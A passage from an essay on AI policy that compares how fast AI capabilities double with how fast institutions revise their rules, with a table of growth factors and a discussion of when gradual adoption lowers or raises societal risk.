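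Any other combination follows from the same formula:

growth during one revision = 2^(revision time / doubling time)

| Time to revise the rules | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 times | 8 times | 3 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 23 times | 6 times |
| 3 years | 4,096 times | 512 times | 35 times |

The benefit of gradual spread depends only on how fast institutions adapt relative to how fast AI improves. A government that revises its rules twice as fast gets the same benefit as if AI had improved half as fast. Most proposals for giving institutions more time to adapt involve slowing AI down, but speeding up the institutions would serve the same purpose.

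A doubling time of seven months instead of three reduces the table's three-year figure from 4,096 to 35. Recent measurements are too uncertain to rely on one column, because testers need tasks that a strong system fails in order to find its limits, and very long tasks are difficult to devise and expensive to time. The trend also may not continue for three years.

Task length is also a poor measure of social impact. A system that can do tasks 512 times as long is not 512 times as dangerous or useful, and firms may take years to trust it with such work. Some rules, such as the fair information principles of 1973, hardly go out of date because they do not depend on how capable computers are. Rules that assume a particular level of ability go out of date most easily. For example, requiring a person to check every decision makes sense only while people can understand what they are checking.

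### The conditions for each side

Gradual spread lowers the risk if harm appears early, people can recognise it and trace its cause, and someone has both the power and a reason to respond. The response must also work on the next system, and people must respond faster than the systems change. To stop attacks by criminals and terrorists, defenders also need to have the strongest systems before the attackers do. Ordinary computer crime comes close to meeting these conditions. A company that notices a break-in can often repair the flaw, and the repair also protects it from stronger attackers who would have used the same route.

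Gradual spread raises the risk if each step is too small to prompt an investigation, or if people grow careless with familiarity or give up the skills and bargaining power they would need to change course. These dangers are greatest where each decision benefits whoever makes it but harms society as a whole, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. More time would help only if people used it to measure the harm and keep some ability to refuse.

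If AI research accelerates as it does in Davidson's model, the pace of adoption will matter much less. The public could spend ten years learning to use chatbots sensibly and then have three years or fewer to deal with systems that can do every job.
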